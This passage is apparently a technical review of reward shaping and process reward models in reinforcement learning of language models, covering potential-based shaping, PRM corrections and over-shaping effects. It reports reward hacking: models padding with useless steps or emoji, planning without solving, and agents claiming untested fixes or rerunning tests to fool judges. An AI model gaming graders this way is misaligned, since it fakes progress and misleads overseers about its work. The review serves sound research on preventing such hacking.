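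Here Φ acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from the credit to make training less noisy. It doesn't change the average update. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\nabla$ is the direction in the model's parameters that raises the quantity after it, the average effect of subtracting Φ(s) is proportional to

$$\Phi(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \Phi(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

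because the probabilities always add up to 1.

The potential does change the amount of noise. Say the agent fixes the bug in 25% of its attempts overall, but in 90% of those that reach a certain state. With the group average as the baseline, a step taken from that state receives +0.75 or −0.25, and the average squared credit is about 0.51. With Φ = 0.9 as the baseline, the step receives +0.1 or −0.9, and the average squared credit falls to 0.09. A bad potential can increase the noise. If Φ were 0.1 in that state, the average squared credit would be 0.73, higher than with the group average as the baseline.

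Ng and colleagues' theorem does not rule out that kind of damage, because it concerns only which policy is best. It does not cover how quickly training approaches that policy or how close the model will be when the computing budget runs out. If the developer multiplied the test fractions by 100, the best policy would be unchanged, but an outcome difference of 1 would be hard to detect among step credits of 60 and 90. The simple averaging argument also does not cover GRPO's clipping or its division by the standard deviation.

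The ideal potential is the long-run value of each state, which for a pass-or-fail task is the chance of success from there. In a grid where moves went as intended 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues approximated it as the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Language model tasks seldom have such a formula. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of success by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish its partial solutions many times. Those extra completions made up 91% of all the text the model generated, so ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates with the same amount of generated text that this method needed for 50.

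Shaping with a good potential Φ gives older reinforcement learning methods a head start. These methods store an estimate of how well each action will turn out, and *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping with Φ leads to the same updates as setting the initial estimates according to Φ. GRPO stores no such estimates, so it doesn't get this head start.

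The potential can also vary during training without changing which policy is best, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* points out. The effect on training stability is less clear. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, surveys twelve families of changing rewards and describes the relation between the speed of change and the learner's stability as unresolved.

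### Giving up the guarantee on purpose

Some developers prefer a signal with more influence. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that exact shaping is rarely practical in complex environments, where nobody knows the true potential, and accepts a weaker guarantee to make learning easier. With exact shaping, even an inaccurate potential leaves the goal unchanged, so the practical difficulty is finding one that helps learning.

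*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to relax the guarantee by degrees. A frozen general-purpose model compares an agent's situation with an ordered list of milestones, taken from the task description and one successful attempt by an expert. The agent's position on the list gives Φ. The rewards that follow a step are added up with an extra discount factor ρ that does not appear in $F$, so the potentials of the states in between no longer cancel. With ρ = 0.9 and no other discount, the potential of the state right after a step has weight 0.1, the following one has 0.09, and so on for the states before the end of an attempt. An agent that makes progress early and keeps it therefore gets more credit than one that makes the same progress late.

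Zhao and colleagues compared this with outcome-only GRPO on simulated household tasks and science experiments, using three small models and three random seeds for each setting. Their method had higher success rates in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The main comparison doesn't include an exact potential-based version with ρ = 1, so the gain could come from the broken cancellation or from giving each step its own credit. They state that their objective no longer has the classical guarantee.

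### Process reward models

Adding step scores from a PRM usually breaks the guarantee by accident. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, so the running total of the scores is a potential, and each new score is the change in that total. The guarantee also requires subtracting the total at the last step, which is usually left out. Without that subtraction, a solution with more approved lines gets more reward, whether or not its answer is right.

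In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, a short paper at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 attempts at 5,750 exam questions from many subjects. The dataset labels each line of reasoning +1 if good and −1 if poor, and marks each final answer right or wrong. If a right answer adds 1, a wrong answer with eight good lines totals 8, more than the 6 for a right answer with five good lines.

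About 30% of the attempts with the highest total for their question were wrong. These wrong attempts made up 3.2% of the dataset, while all top-scoring attempts made up 10.6%. Another 44.8% of the dataset consisted of right answers that scored below the top. Many of these would have scored below a longer right answer, which pushes the model towards length more than towards error. DELTA, an earlier correction, nearly eliminated right answers that scored below the top, but it raised the share of top-scoring wrong attempts to 13.5% of the dataset.

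Forbes and colleagues adapted two corrections from earlier work on reward shaping. Generalized reward matching (GRM) subtracts the attempt's average step score from each of its step scores:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

One method subtracts the mean score, so scores of +1, +1 and −1 become +2/3, +2/3 and −4/3, which add up to zero. The other method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), compares step rewards with outcome rewards. It raises the step rewards of a correct attempt if they fall below the best available, and lowers those of a wrong attempt if they would let it match a correct one. With either method, no wrong attempt scored highest and no correct attempt scored below the best available.

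For GRM, this result follows from the arithmetic, because the rewards for every right answer total 1 and those for every wrong answer total 0, whatever the PRM's scores are. Forbes and colleagues checked recorded attempts and did not train a model on the corrected rewards. Their data therefore show that the uncorrected scores create an incentive to hack, which models do learn to exploit in other experiments, but not whether the corrected scores improve learning.

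Combining GRM with GRPO also creates a problem. If GRPO uses only the total reward, the PRM's scores cancel out and the method reduces to outcome-only training. If each step is credited with its own and later rewards, the scores have an effect again, but they can change the goal. Suppose the first three steps of a solution score 0 and the model can end with a fourth step that scores either 1 or 0. Choosing the high-scoring ending raises the average to 0.25, so the last step receives +0.75 and each earlier step receives −0.25. Because the last step isn't credited with the earlier steps' negative rewards, training would favour that ending even if it cut the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points. With a true potential, the shaping reward for the last step is −Φ(s) for either ending, so only the outcome reward can differ between them.

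## How do models exploit rewards for intermediate steps?

Forbes and colleagues found many wrong answers among the highest-scoring attempts in a recorded dataset. In training, the problem can grow, because the model writes its own attempts and each update makes the high-scoring kind more common. The model's eventual behavior depends on which steps the scorer overrates and how the training method combines the scores.

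### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A step can be correct without helping. Restating the question or naming a method introduces no error, so a process reward model (PRM) that checks for errors tends to score such steps highly, and the model being trained can write any number of them.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that exploited step rewards. The model earned 5 points for a correct final answer to a math problem, plus up to 1 point for each step, as scored by a process reward model (PRM). Six useless steps scored at 0.9 each would earn more than a correct answer. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which the PRM scored at 0.98 and 0.93, without working anything out. It then wrote single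 words and emoji, which earned 0.1 to 0.2 each, and its total reward reached 146.42.

The labels in the PRM's training data help explain the high scores. A program marked a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. A useless step doesn't prevent a later attempt from succeeding, so it can easily get the same label as a useful one.

Gao and colleagues compared several rewards by the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems:

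| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 |
| Right answers only | 30.58 |
| Right answers and a learned outcome reward model | 30.57 |
| Right answers and a PRM | 11.16 |
| Right answers and a PRM with Clip | 30.30 |
| Right answers and a PRM with Delta | 30.68 |
| Right answers and a PRM with both | 31.44 |

The 11.16% comes from the first of five passes through the data, because performance degraded in later passes. The learned outcome model made no difference, presumably because a program was already checking the answers.

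Clip and Delta are the two fixes that Gao and colleagues proposed. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, for example, "Understand pattern" earns 0 instead of 0.98, and an emoji that scored 0.2 now earns −0.6. Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next step's score. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, they receive 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The last step receives only the reward for the final answer. The differences add up to 0.9, the first step's score, no matter how many steps follow. This resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because the total still depends on how the model writes its first step. But the first step's score is at most 1 and a right answer earns 5, so a wrong solution can't score higher than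 a right one.

Together, the fixes turned a large loss into a gain of 0.86 percentage points over rewarding correct answers alone. Gao and colleagues also report gains on nearly every measure for five other models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. Simpler fixes, such as a fixed penalty per step or an adjustment for length, were less reliable because they could still give a correct solution a higher total reward when the team padded it with repeated text.

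### More steps, higher totals

A model that adds useless steps exploits errors in the scores, but summing the scores rewards longer solutions even when every score is accurate. If each step scores 0.9 and a model splits a correct three-step solution into twelve smaller steps, its total rises from 2.7 to 10.8, although the answer is no better.

Step rewards can also encourage models to write too few steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tried subtracting an average step score from every step, so solutions with more steps lost more. Their model learned to put its entire solution into one step, which left the PRM with no intermediate steps to score.

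### Avoiding steps that could be wrong

A model seldom makes errors when planning but often does when calculating or editing a program. If the reward penalizes errors and the model can't finish the task without risking some, it may score higher by continuing to plan.

In a training example from Cheng and colleagues, a model had to rotate a point in the complex plane. It wrote three steps of planning and six of working, and several of the working steps were wrong. Each step's credit was its own score from the process reward model plus the scores of all later steps. The planning steps got +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six working steps got negative credit. Two of those six had positive scores of their own, but the errors after them made their totals negative. The model learned to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it.

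With summed scores, training collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

When researchers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rate each solution by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues brought this idea into training. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, then step $t$ receives

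$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice they use a smooth approximation, which puts most of the weight on the lowest scores. The difference from summing is easy to see in a four-step solution with one error (leaving out the average that training subtracts afterwards):

| Step | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
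|---|---|---|---|
| States a plan | +0.9 | +1.9 | −0.7 |
| Sets up the right equation | +0.9 | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| Makes an arithmetic error | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Continues from the wrong number | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives positive credit even to the error, while taking their minimum gives negative credit to the error and every step before it, much as an outcome reward does for a wrong answer. Using the minimum also removes the incentive to add padding, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

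With the minimum, the model from the collapsed run reached an average of 49.3% without any verified answers, compared with 48.3% for training on verified answers alone. The PRM runs also needed about 30% as many updates as training on verified answers alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Combining the PRM with verified answers for a tenth of the problems gave an average of 53.3%. Most of that gain comes from one test of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. On the other four tests, the three methods average between 45.3% and 46.0%.

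These scores are for the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect the later failure of the model trained only on PRM scores. Around the 270th update, that model's PRM reward rose while its accuracy dropped sharply. It had started to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that their PRM processes text from left to right, so a harmless opening scores highly even if nothing follows. Taking the minimum doesn't correct this, because a one-step reply has no later step to lower the score. In the example above, a model that stopped after stating its plan would receive +0.9.

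The same kind of failure appeared in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Verified answers helped but didn't prevent every failure. One run used a different model and doubled the step rewards. That model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

Taking the minimum had lowered accuracy in an earlier experiment. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters using two small reward models. One scored the whole solution. The other scored each step, and they combined those scores by taking their average, product, maximum or minimum. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the maximum raised accuracy by 33% relative to the starting model, while the average and the minimum lowered it. On the harder MATH problems, every way of combining step scores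 lowered accuracy. The whole-solution scorer raised accuracy on MATH by 18% in relative terms but didn't improve it on GSM8K.

The experiment is an early sign that rewards for steps can help on easy problems and hurt on hard ones, but it isn't a clean test of process against outcome rewards. The whole-solution scorer had learned to predict whether a solution contained a wrong step, not whether its final answer was right. Pan and colleagues also always gave the combined score at the end, so the method never rewarded a step when it occurred. Using the minimum step score may have failed because the reward model was small. If the model wrongly gives one correct step a low score, the whole solution gets a low score, and a model with 300 million parameters probably made this mistake often.

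### Scores tied to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what a step score means. Their reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that a solution of $T$ steps is still on track at the end is then

$$S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

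and each step receives a reward of $\log(1 - h_t)$. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, these rewards add up to $\log S_T$. If three steps have error probabilities of 5%, 5% and 60%, their rewards are −0.05, −0.05 and −0.92, and $S_T$ is about 0.36. A probability can't exceed 1, so no step can earn more than zero. Ten filler steps with an error probability of 2% each would cost 0.20 in total.

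Zhang and colleagues call this method conditional reward modeling and derive it from potential-based shaping, with $\log S_t$ as the potential. However, they don't subtract the potential at the end, and without verified answers there is no separate task reward to preserve. The total reward is the logarithm of the reward model's estimated probability that the answer is right. The method therefore spreads this learned estimate over the steps, and a wrong solution still scores well if the reward model rates it as probably right.

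Their tests used a 7-billion-parameter model and six sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracies were:

| Reward | PRM scores alone (%) | PRM scores and verified answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| Minimum of the step scores | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5 | 49.7 |

Training on verified answers alone gave 43.7% accuracy. With the ordinary process reward model, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the model's solutions ended by repeating the same line. With the conditional reward model, accuracy showed no such decline during the run.

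Some of the differences between methods amount to only a few problems. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, the conditional reward model scored 43.3% alone and 33.3% when Zhang and colleagues added verified answers. Checking the answers probably didn't make the model worse at the AIME, so a gap of ten points on that test, or three problems, could be noise.

It is also unclear why the method works. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded each step with $1 - h_t$ instead of its logarithm, solutions became very short and accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems fell from 77.8% to 71.4%. One would expect longer solutions, because those rewards are always positive and each extra step adds to the total. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores also led to short solutions and 71.4% accuracy. The conditional reward model needed both its new kind of estimate and the logarithm, but the way rewards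 add up across steps doesn't explain the results of leaving one out.

### Writing for the judge

For work that is hard to check, developers often have a general-purpose language model grade an agent's transcript. The agent writes most of that transcript, so it can raise its score by changing the text without improving the work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score $J$ as

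$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the work, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The biases include a preference for long answers, for flattery and for work that declares itself correct. Reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$ while real quality stays the same or falls.

The formula describes judges that grade a whole answer, but a judge that grades steps reads the same kind of text. A bug-repair agent could write that it has confirmed a fix it never tested. If the judge gives the edit a high score because of that claim, training makes such claims more common. Under GRPO, even a small bias in the judge's scores can have a large effect when several attempts are equally good, just as a small bonus can.

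An agent can also take actions that only look like good work. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a judge helps decide whether an agent followed a good workflow, such as repeatedly fixing a problem and trying again. The agent can pass this check by running the same test command several times without changing the code. To prevent this, a program gives a step −1 if it finds a repeated command, a command that does nothing or another known trick, and 0 otherwise. Because these checks never give a positive reward, the agent can't use them to inflate its total. However, the program can only catch tricks that somebody has listed.

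### Too much of a good thing in video editing

A judge can be right about each step and still cause harm if the model does too much of what the judge approves. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, give a detailed example. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to edit film trailers. The agent can view frames, analyse sound and run editing software, and it has at most 100 turns per attempt. The tasks come from 49 real films and their released trailers. Training used 716 tasks from 43 of the films, and the final test used 81 tasks from the other six. There are four types of task:

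- In Content Selection, the agent picks the shots that belong in a stretch of the trailer from a pool of 21 to 36.
- In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order.
- In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot should start and end.
- In Fine Cut, the pictures are fixed, and the agent chooses dialogue, music and transitions and produces the finished video.

The untrained model averaged between 15 and 22 turns on the first three types and 87 on Fine Cut. The outcome reward is a score between 0 and 1 for the finished work. For Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, a program computes the score by comparing the result with the real trailer. For Rough Cut, the score also includes ratings by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for Fine Cut, it consists only of those ratings.

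A different Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded the individual turns. It gave +1 for useful new information, a verified correction or real progress on the edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for errors and false claims of having checked something. Each turn's score was the average of three judgements. The rules guard against some of the tricks described above, since the judge doesn't see the model's private reasoning and a status update earns nothing by itself. Yang and colleagues say the main drawback of step rewards is the effort needed to specify them accurately.

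Zhao and colleagues added the process reward to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Turn $t$ of attempt $i$ received

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the ordinary advantage and $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ compares the turn's score with the scores of the same-numbered turn in the other attempts at the task. One run had no process reward ($\lambda = 0$) and another kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. A third run continued from the second one's state after 20 updates and reduced the weight at update $u$ according to

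$$\lambda = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u - 20}{10}\right)^3 \quad \text{for } 20 < u < 30$$

The weight drops quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. From update 30 onwards it is zero, and only the outcome counts. Zhao and colleagues then tested each final model four times on every task:

| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed process weight | Decaying process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
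| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model made more than three times as many tool calls as the model trained only on outcomes, and it often reached its limit on turns or text length while still gathering evidence. On Content Selection it scored 0.482, which is worse than before training and almost the same as the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every shot.

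Zhao and colleagues suggest that the process reward first taught the model useful habits, such as looking at the footage and reconsidering its choices. Later the model overused those habits and had too little of its budget left to finish. The judge's rule against repetition wouldn't have stopped this, because it applies only when the agent runs the same command and gets the same output three times in a row. An agent that looks at slightly different frames each time doesn't break the rule.

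Comparing turns with the same number across attempts may also have discouraged the model from finishing. Suppose that on turn 30, seven of eight attempts are still finding useful footage and get +1, while the eighth signals that it is done and gets 0. The process advantage for finishing is then about −2.5. After multiplying by the weight of 0.5, it is about −1.2, enough to more than cancel an outcome advantage of +1.

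Removing the process reward reversed most of the damage, but twenty updates after the reward's weight reached zero, the model still made almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only model and hit a limit more often. It scored slightly lower than the outcome-only model on Content Selection and Rough Cut, and somewhat higher on Narrative Sequencing.

Fine Cut is the exception, since the process reward helped there even with a fixed weight. The decaying weight raised the score from 0.201 to 0.293, a relative gain of about 45%. Zhao and colleagues think this is because long attempts mix good and bad turns, and an outcome reward treats them all alike. They had the process judge grade the untrained model's turns and measured the mixture in each attempt as

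$$\frac{2\min(n_+, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of good and bad turns. The result is 0 if all the graded turns are of one kind and 1 if there are equally many of both. Fine Cut averaged 0.651, and the other types ranged from 0.297 to 0.390.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of task length. Fine Cut is also the only type in which the agent must produce a finished video with sound, and the only one whose outcome score comes entirely from a language model. The outcome judge and the process judge are different models from the same family, so they may share biases, and some of the gain could come from matching those biases. The measure of mixture also depends on the process judge.

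Each setting had only one training run. Testing every task four times shows how much a finished model's results vary, but not how much a second training run would differ. The decay may have helped because it stopped the process reward at the right moment, or because the model received less process reward overall. A run with a small constant weight would help to separate these explanations, and a run with a higher turn limit would show how much of the fixed-weight model's performance loss came from running out of turns.

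## Does heavy shaping make models narrower or more brittle?

The video-editing agent with a constant process weight overused its habits on the kinds of task it had trained on. According to the over-shaping claim, a model that learns from detailed rewards may also lose ability on other tasks, or variety in its solutions, even while its score on the training task rises. The evidence is mixed. One careful experiment supports the claim for one model size, other experiments suggest the opposite, and outcome rewards can narrow a model too.

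### What counts as narrow or brittle

The most familiar measure is out-of-domain performance, but the result depends on how far the new tasks are from the training tasks. A model trained to control a household robot might be tested on new instructions in the same simulated kitchen, or on history questions. A drop on the history questions could matter little to someone who only needs the model to control the robot.

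A second measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model's average success rate can rise while its pass@128 falls. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in 0.1%. Its average success rate rises from 6% to 45%, but its average pass@128 drops from about 96% to 56% because it almost never solves the second problem anymore.

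Entropy measures the randomness in a model's choice of each token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06. When entropy falls close to zero, the attempts in a GRPO group become nearly identical and training has little left to compare. Low entropy isn't always bad, though, since a model should be certain about some tokens.

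Brittleness in the strict sense means failing after a small change to the task, such as a renamed tool or a goal moved to a different corner. In studies that compare rewards, researchers have tested this least.

### Four rewards for planning a trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the claim. It uses TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. A user might ask for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for under $1,400. The agent searches a database of flights, restaurants, attractions and places to stay, then writes an itinerary. The plan succeeds only if a program finds that it meets all eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and all the user's own requirements, such as the budget.

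The densest reward adds up five numbers: the share of rules met, the share of requirements met, a point for meeting every rule, a point for meeting every requirement, and a point for success. The semi-sparse reward keeps only the three all-or-nothing points, and the sparsest keeps only the point for success. For a user with two requirements, the rewards would be:

| Plan | Densest | Semi-sparse | Success only |
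|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 4 of 8 rules and 1 requirement | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meets 7 of 8 rules and both requirements | 2.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Meets everything | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A staged reward used the densest version for the first two passes through the training tasks, the semi-sparse version for the next two, and a success-only reward for the last pass. All four rewards come at the end of the attempt, so the experiment tests partial credit rather than rewards for individual steps.

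Wu and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 1,198 successful attempts by a larger model, then ran GRPO on 1,000 travel tasks. For the out-of-domain test, the models answered seven sets of factual questions with a Wikipedia search engine as their only tool. Each cell below gives success on 1,000 new travel tasks, then the average score on the questions, both in per cent:

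| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 / 11.5 | 12.2 / 30.7 | 19.7 / 41.9 |
| Densest | 33.1 / 24.3 | 47.0 / 31.6 | 62.8 / 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 / 25.6 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 58.9 / 42.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 / 21.8 | 46.6 / 31.6 | 60.9 / 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 / 16.9 | 49.9 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.1 |

At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with the densest reward was the best at travel planning but the worst at question answering. Its average score across seven question-answering sets fell 5.2 points from its level before reinforcement learning, with a drop on every set. Bamboogle accounted for nearly half of the total loss, falling from 53.6% to 37.6%, but the average would still have fallen by 3.3 points without it. Wu and colleagues conclude that an overly dense, task-specific reward makes the model overfit to the travel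 format.

Reward density alone can't explain the losses, because the model rewarded only for success also lost 3.2 points. Only the semi-sparse reward left the 7-billion-parameter model better at the questions than before training, but the model's travel success was 3.9 points lower than with the densest reward.

The smaller models didn't have this problem. At 1.5 billion parameters, every reward improved the out-of-domain average, and the densest reward beat the success-only reward by 2.5 points. At 3 billion, these two rewards tied. The staged reward generalised best at 3 billion and worst at 1.5 billion, which is hard to reconcile with any simple rule about density. The only consistent pattern was that the semi-sparse reward had a higher out-of-domain average than both the densest and the sparsest at every size.

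Model size also changed which reward worked best for travel planning itself. The two smaller models did best with the staged reward, and the largest did best with the densest reward. The success-only reward was never the best. Wu and colleagues think small models struggle to work out which parts of a long attempt mattered and so need guidance early on, while a stronger model can use detailed feedback directly. But some of the gaps are small. With 1,000 test tasks, chance alone can move a score near 60% by a point or two, so 62.8% against 60.9% is weak evidence for any ranking. Wu and colleagues also give only one result for each combination of model and reward, so it is unclear how much a second training run would differ.

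Another of their experiments suggests that the amount of training matters as well as the reward. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model with the same staged reward on 2,000 tasks instead of 1,000. Travel success rose slightly, from 49.9% to 50.8%, while the average on the questions fell from 35.0% to 32.2%. That drop is about as large as most of the differences between rewards at this model size.

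Wu and colleagues acknowledge that question answering was their only out-of-domain test and that larger models may behave differently. They also made tools fail at random during training but tested the models with tools that always worked, so the results show how noise affects learning but not whether a trained agent can cope with a broken tool.

### Denser rewards that helped on unseen tasks

An experiment with simulated robots had nearly the opposite result. In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. In one environment, EB-ALFRED, it carries out household instructions through actions such as "find a HandTowel". In the other, EB-Manipulation, it moves a robot arm by specifying coordinates, angles and whether the gripper is open. The researchers trained the model on tasks that test basic skills, complex instructions and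 visual perception, and held back the tasks that test common sense and spatial awareness.

The reward had three parts. The first was for finishing the task, and the second was for reaching each subgoal for the first time, such as meeting one of the conditions that define success. The third shaped the agent's behaviour. It penalised impossible household actions, such as picking up an object with full hands, and rewarded or penalised the agent based on how accurately it described the scene before moving the arm.

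On the unseen household tasks, the full reward led to 60% success, compared with 46% when only success was rewarded. On the unseen arm tasks, the gain was 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger gain on household tasks to their longer horizon, which makes credit assignment harder. Using only the subgoals or only the behaviour rewards gave limited gains.

Before reinforcement learning, the model already completed 47% of the unseen household tasks, so training on success alone had not improved its generalisation there. On the arm tasks, training with the outcome reward did improve it, raising success from 32.3% to about 41.7%, and the extra rewards added only a little more.

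Chen and colleagues also ran two earlier training methods that use no step rewards, starting from the same fine-tuned model. On household tasks of the kinds seen in training, average success rose slightly, from 62% to 65% and 66%. On the unseen tasks, it fell from 47% to 30% and 33%, so the models narrowed without any shaping. The reward can't be the whole cause, since the team's own run with only a success reward stayed at 46%. Their method also assigns credit differently, estimating future reward once per turn. When they estimated it for every token instead, success on the unseen household tasks dropped from 60% to 48%, even with all three parts of the reward.

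The "unseen" tasks are only modestly new, since they come from the same two benchmarks and use the same simulators and kinds of action. The household scores all come in steps of two percentage points, which suggests 50 tasks per category, so the 14-point gain would amount to about 14 tasks. A model could pass this test and still have become worse at answering questions, which Wu and colleagues measured.

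### Outcome rewards narrow models too

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from models rewarded only for correct answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared such models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

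Yue and colleagues also found that average accuracy rose during training while pass@256 fell. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the models quicker to find solutions they could already produce, but didn't give them new ones. Six training algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, gave similar results. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend what it could solve.

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the original model had a sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Luck seems to explain little of either model's success on those problems, but they checked only a handful from the harder AIME competition.

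Training can make a model narrower because an update can't reinforce a rare solution that doesn't appear among the attempts at a problem. That solution may become rarer still as the common ones gain probability. *RSPO* (2026), a paper on agents that act over many turns, makes a similar argument about sparse outcome rewards. It proposes using dense rewards to counter this narrowing by finding a wider range of attempts, and outcome rewards for the final training objective.

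Researchers disagree about whether outcome training reduces the number of problems a model can solve. Wen and colleagues found no reduction when they counted only solutions with sound reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a well-chosen sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its original ability. With outcome rewards on AppWorld, at least one of the 32 attempts at each training task soon succeeded. The effect may depend on whether training keeps producing successes on hard problems or mostly improves performance on easy ones.

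Yue and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones and didn't compare different rewards, so their result doesn't show that process rewards would have preserved more variety. But it does mean that a drop in pass@k after training with process rewards doesn't prove over-shaping, since an outcome reward might have caused the same drop.

### Variety under step rewards and outcome rewards

Unlike Yue and colleagues, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without process rewards in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about data by writing and running code. One version's reward depended only on the final answer. The other version got half its reward from the final answer and half from the average score that a process reward model gave its steps.

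With the outcome reward alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 updates and the training reward stopped rising. With step scores mixed in, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept climbing. Pass@3 improved only with step scores, so the denser reward did better on every measure of variety in this study.

The result may depend on how Qiu and colleagues built their scorer. An agent that opens an unfamiliar file often guesses a column name, gets an error and corrects itself. Existing process reward models tended to penalise such guesses heavily. Theirs distinguishes correctable mistakes from fatal ones and can run code to check what the agent did. A scorer that penalised every error would discourage exploration and might well make a model narrower.

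Step scores may also have helped simply by giving the model something to learn from when every attempt in a group had the same outcome. Qiu and colleagues used groups of four, so at a success rate of 80% this would happen about 41% of the time. Larger groups or harder tasks might have kept the outcome-trained model improving too. Three attempts are also far too few to show the losses that Yue and colleagues saw with hundreds.

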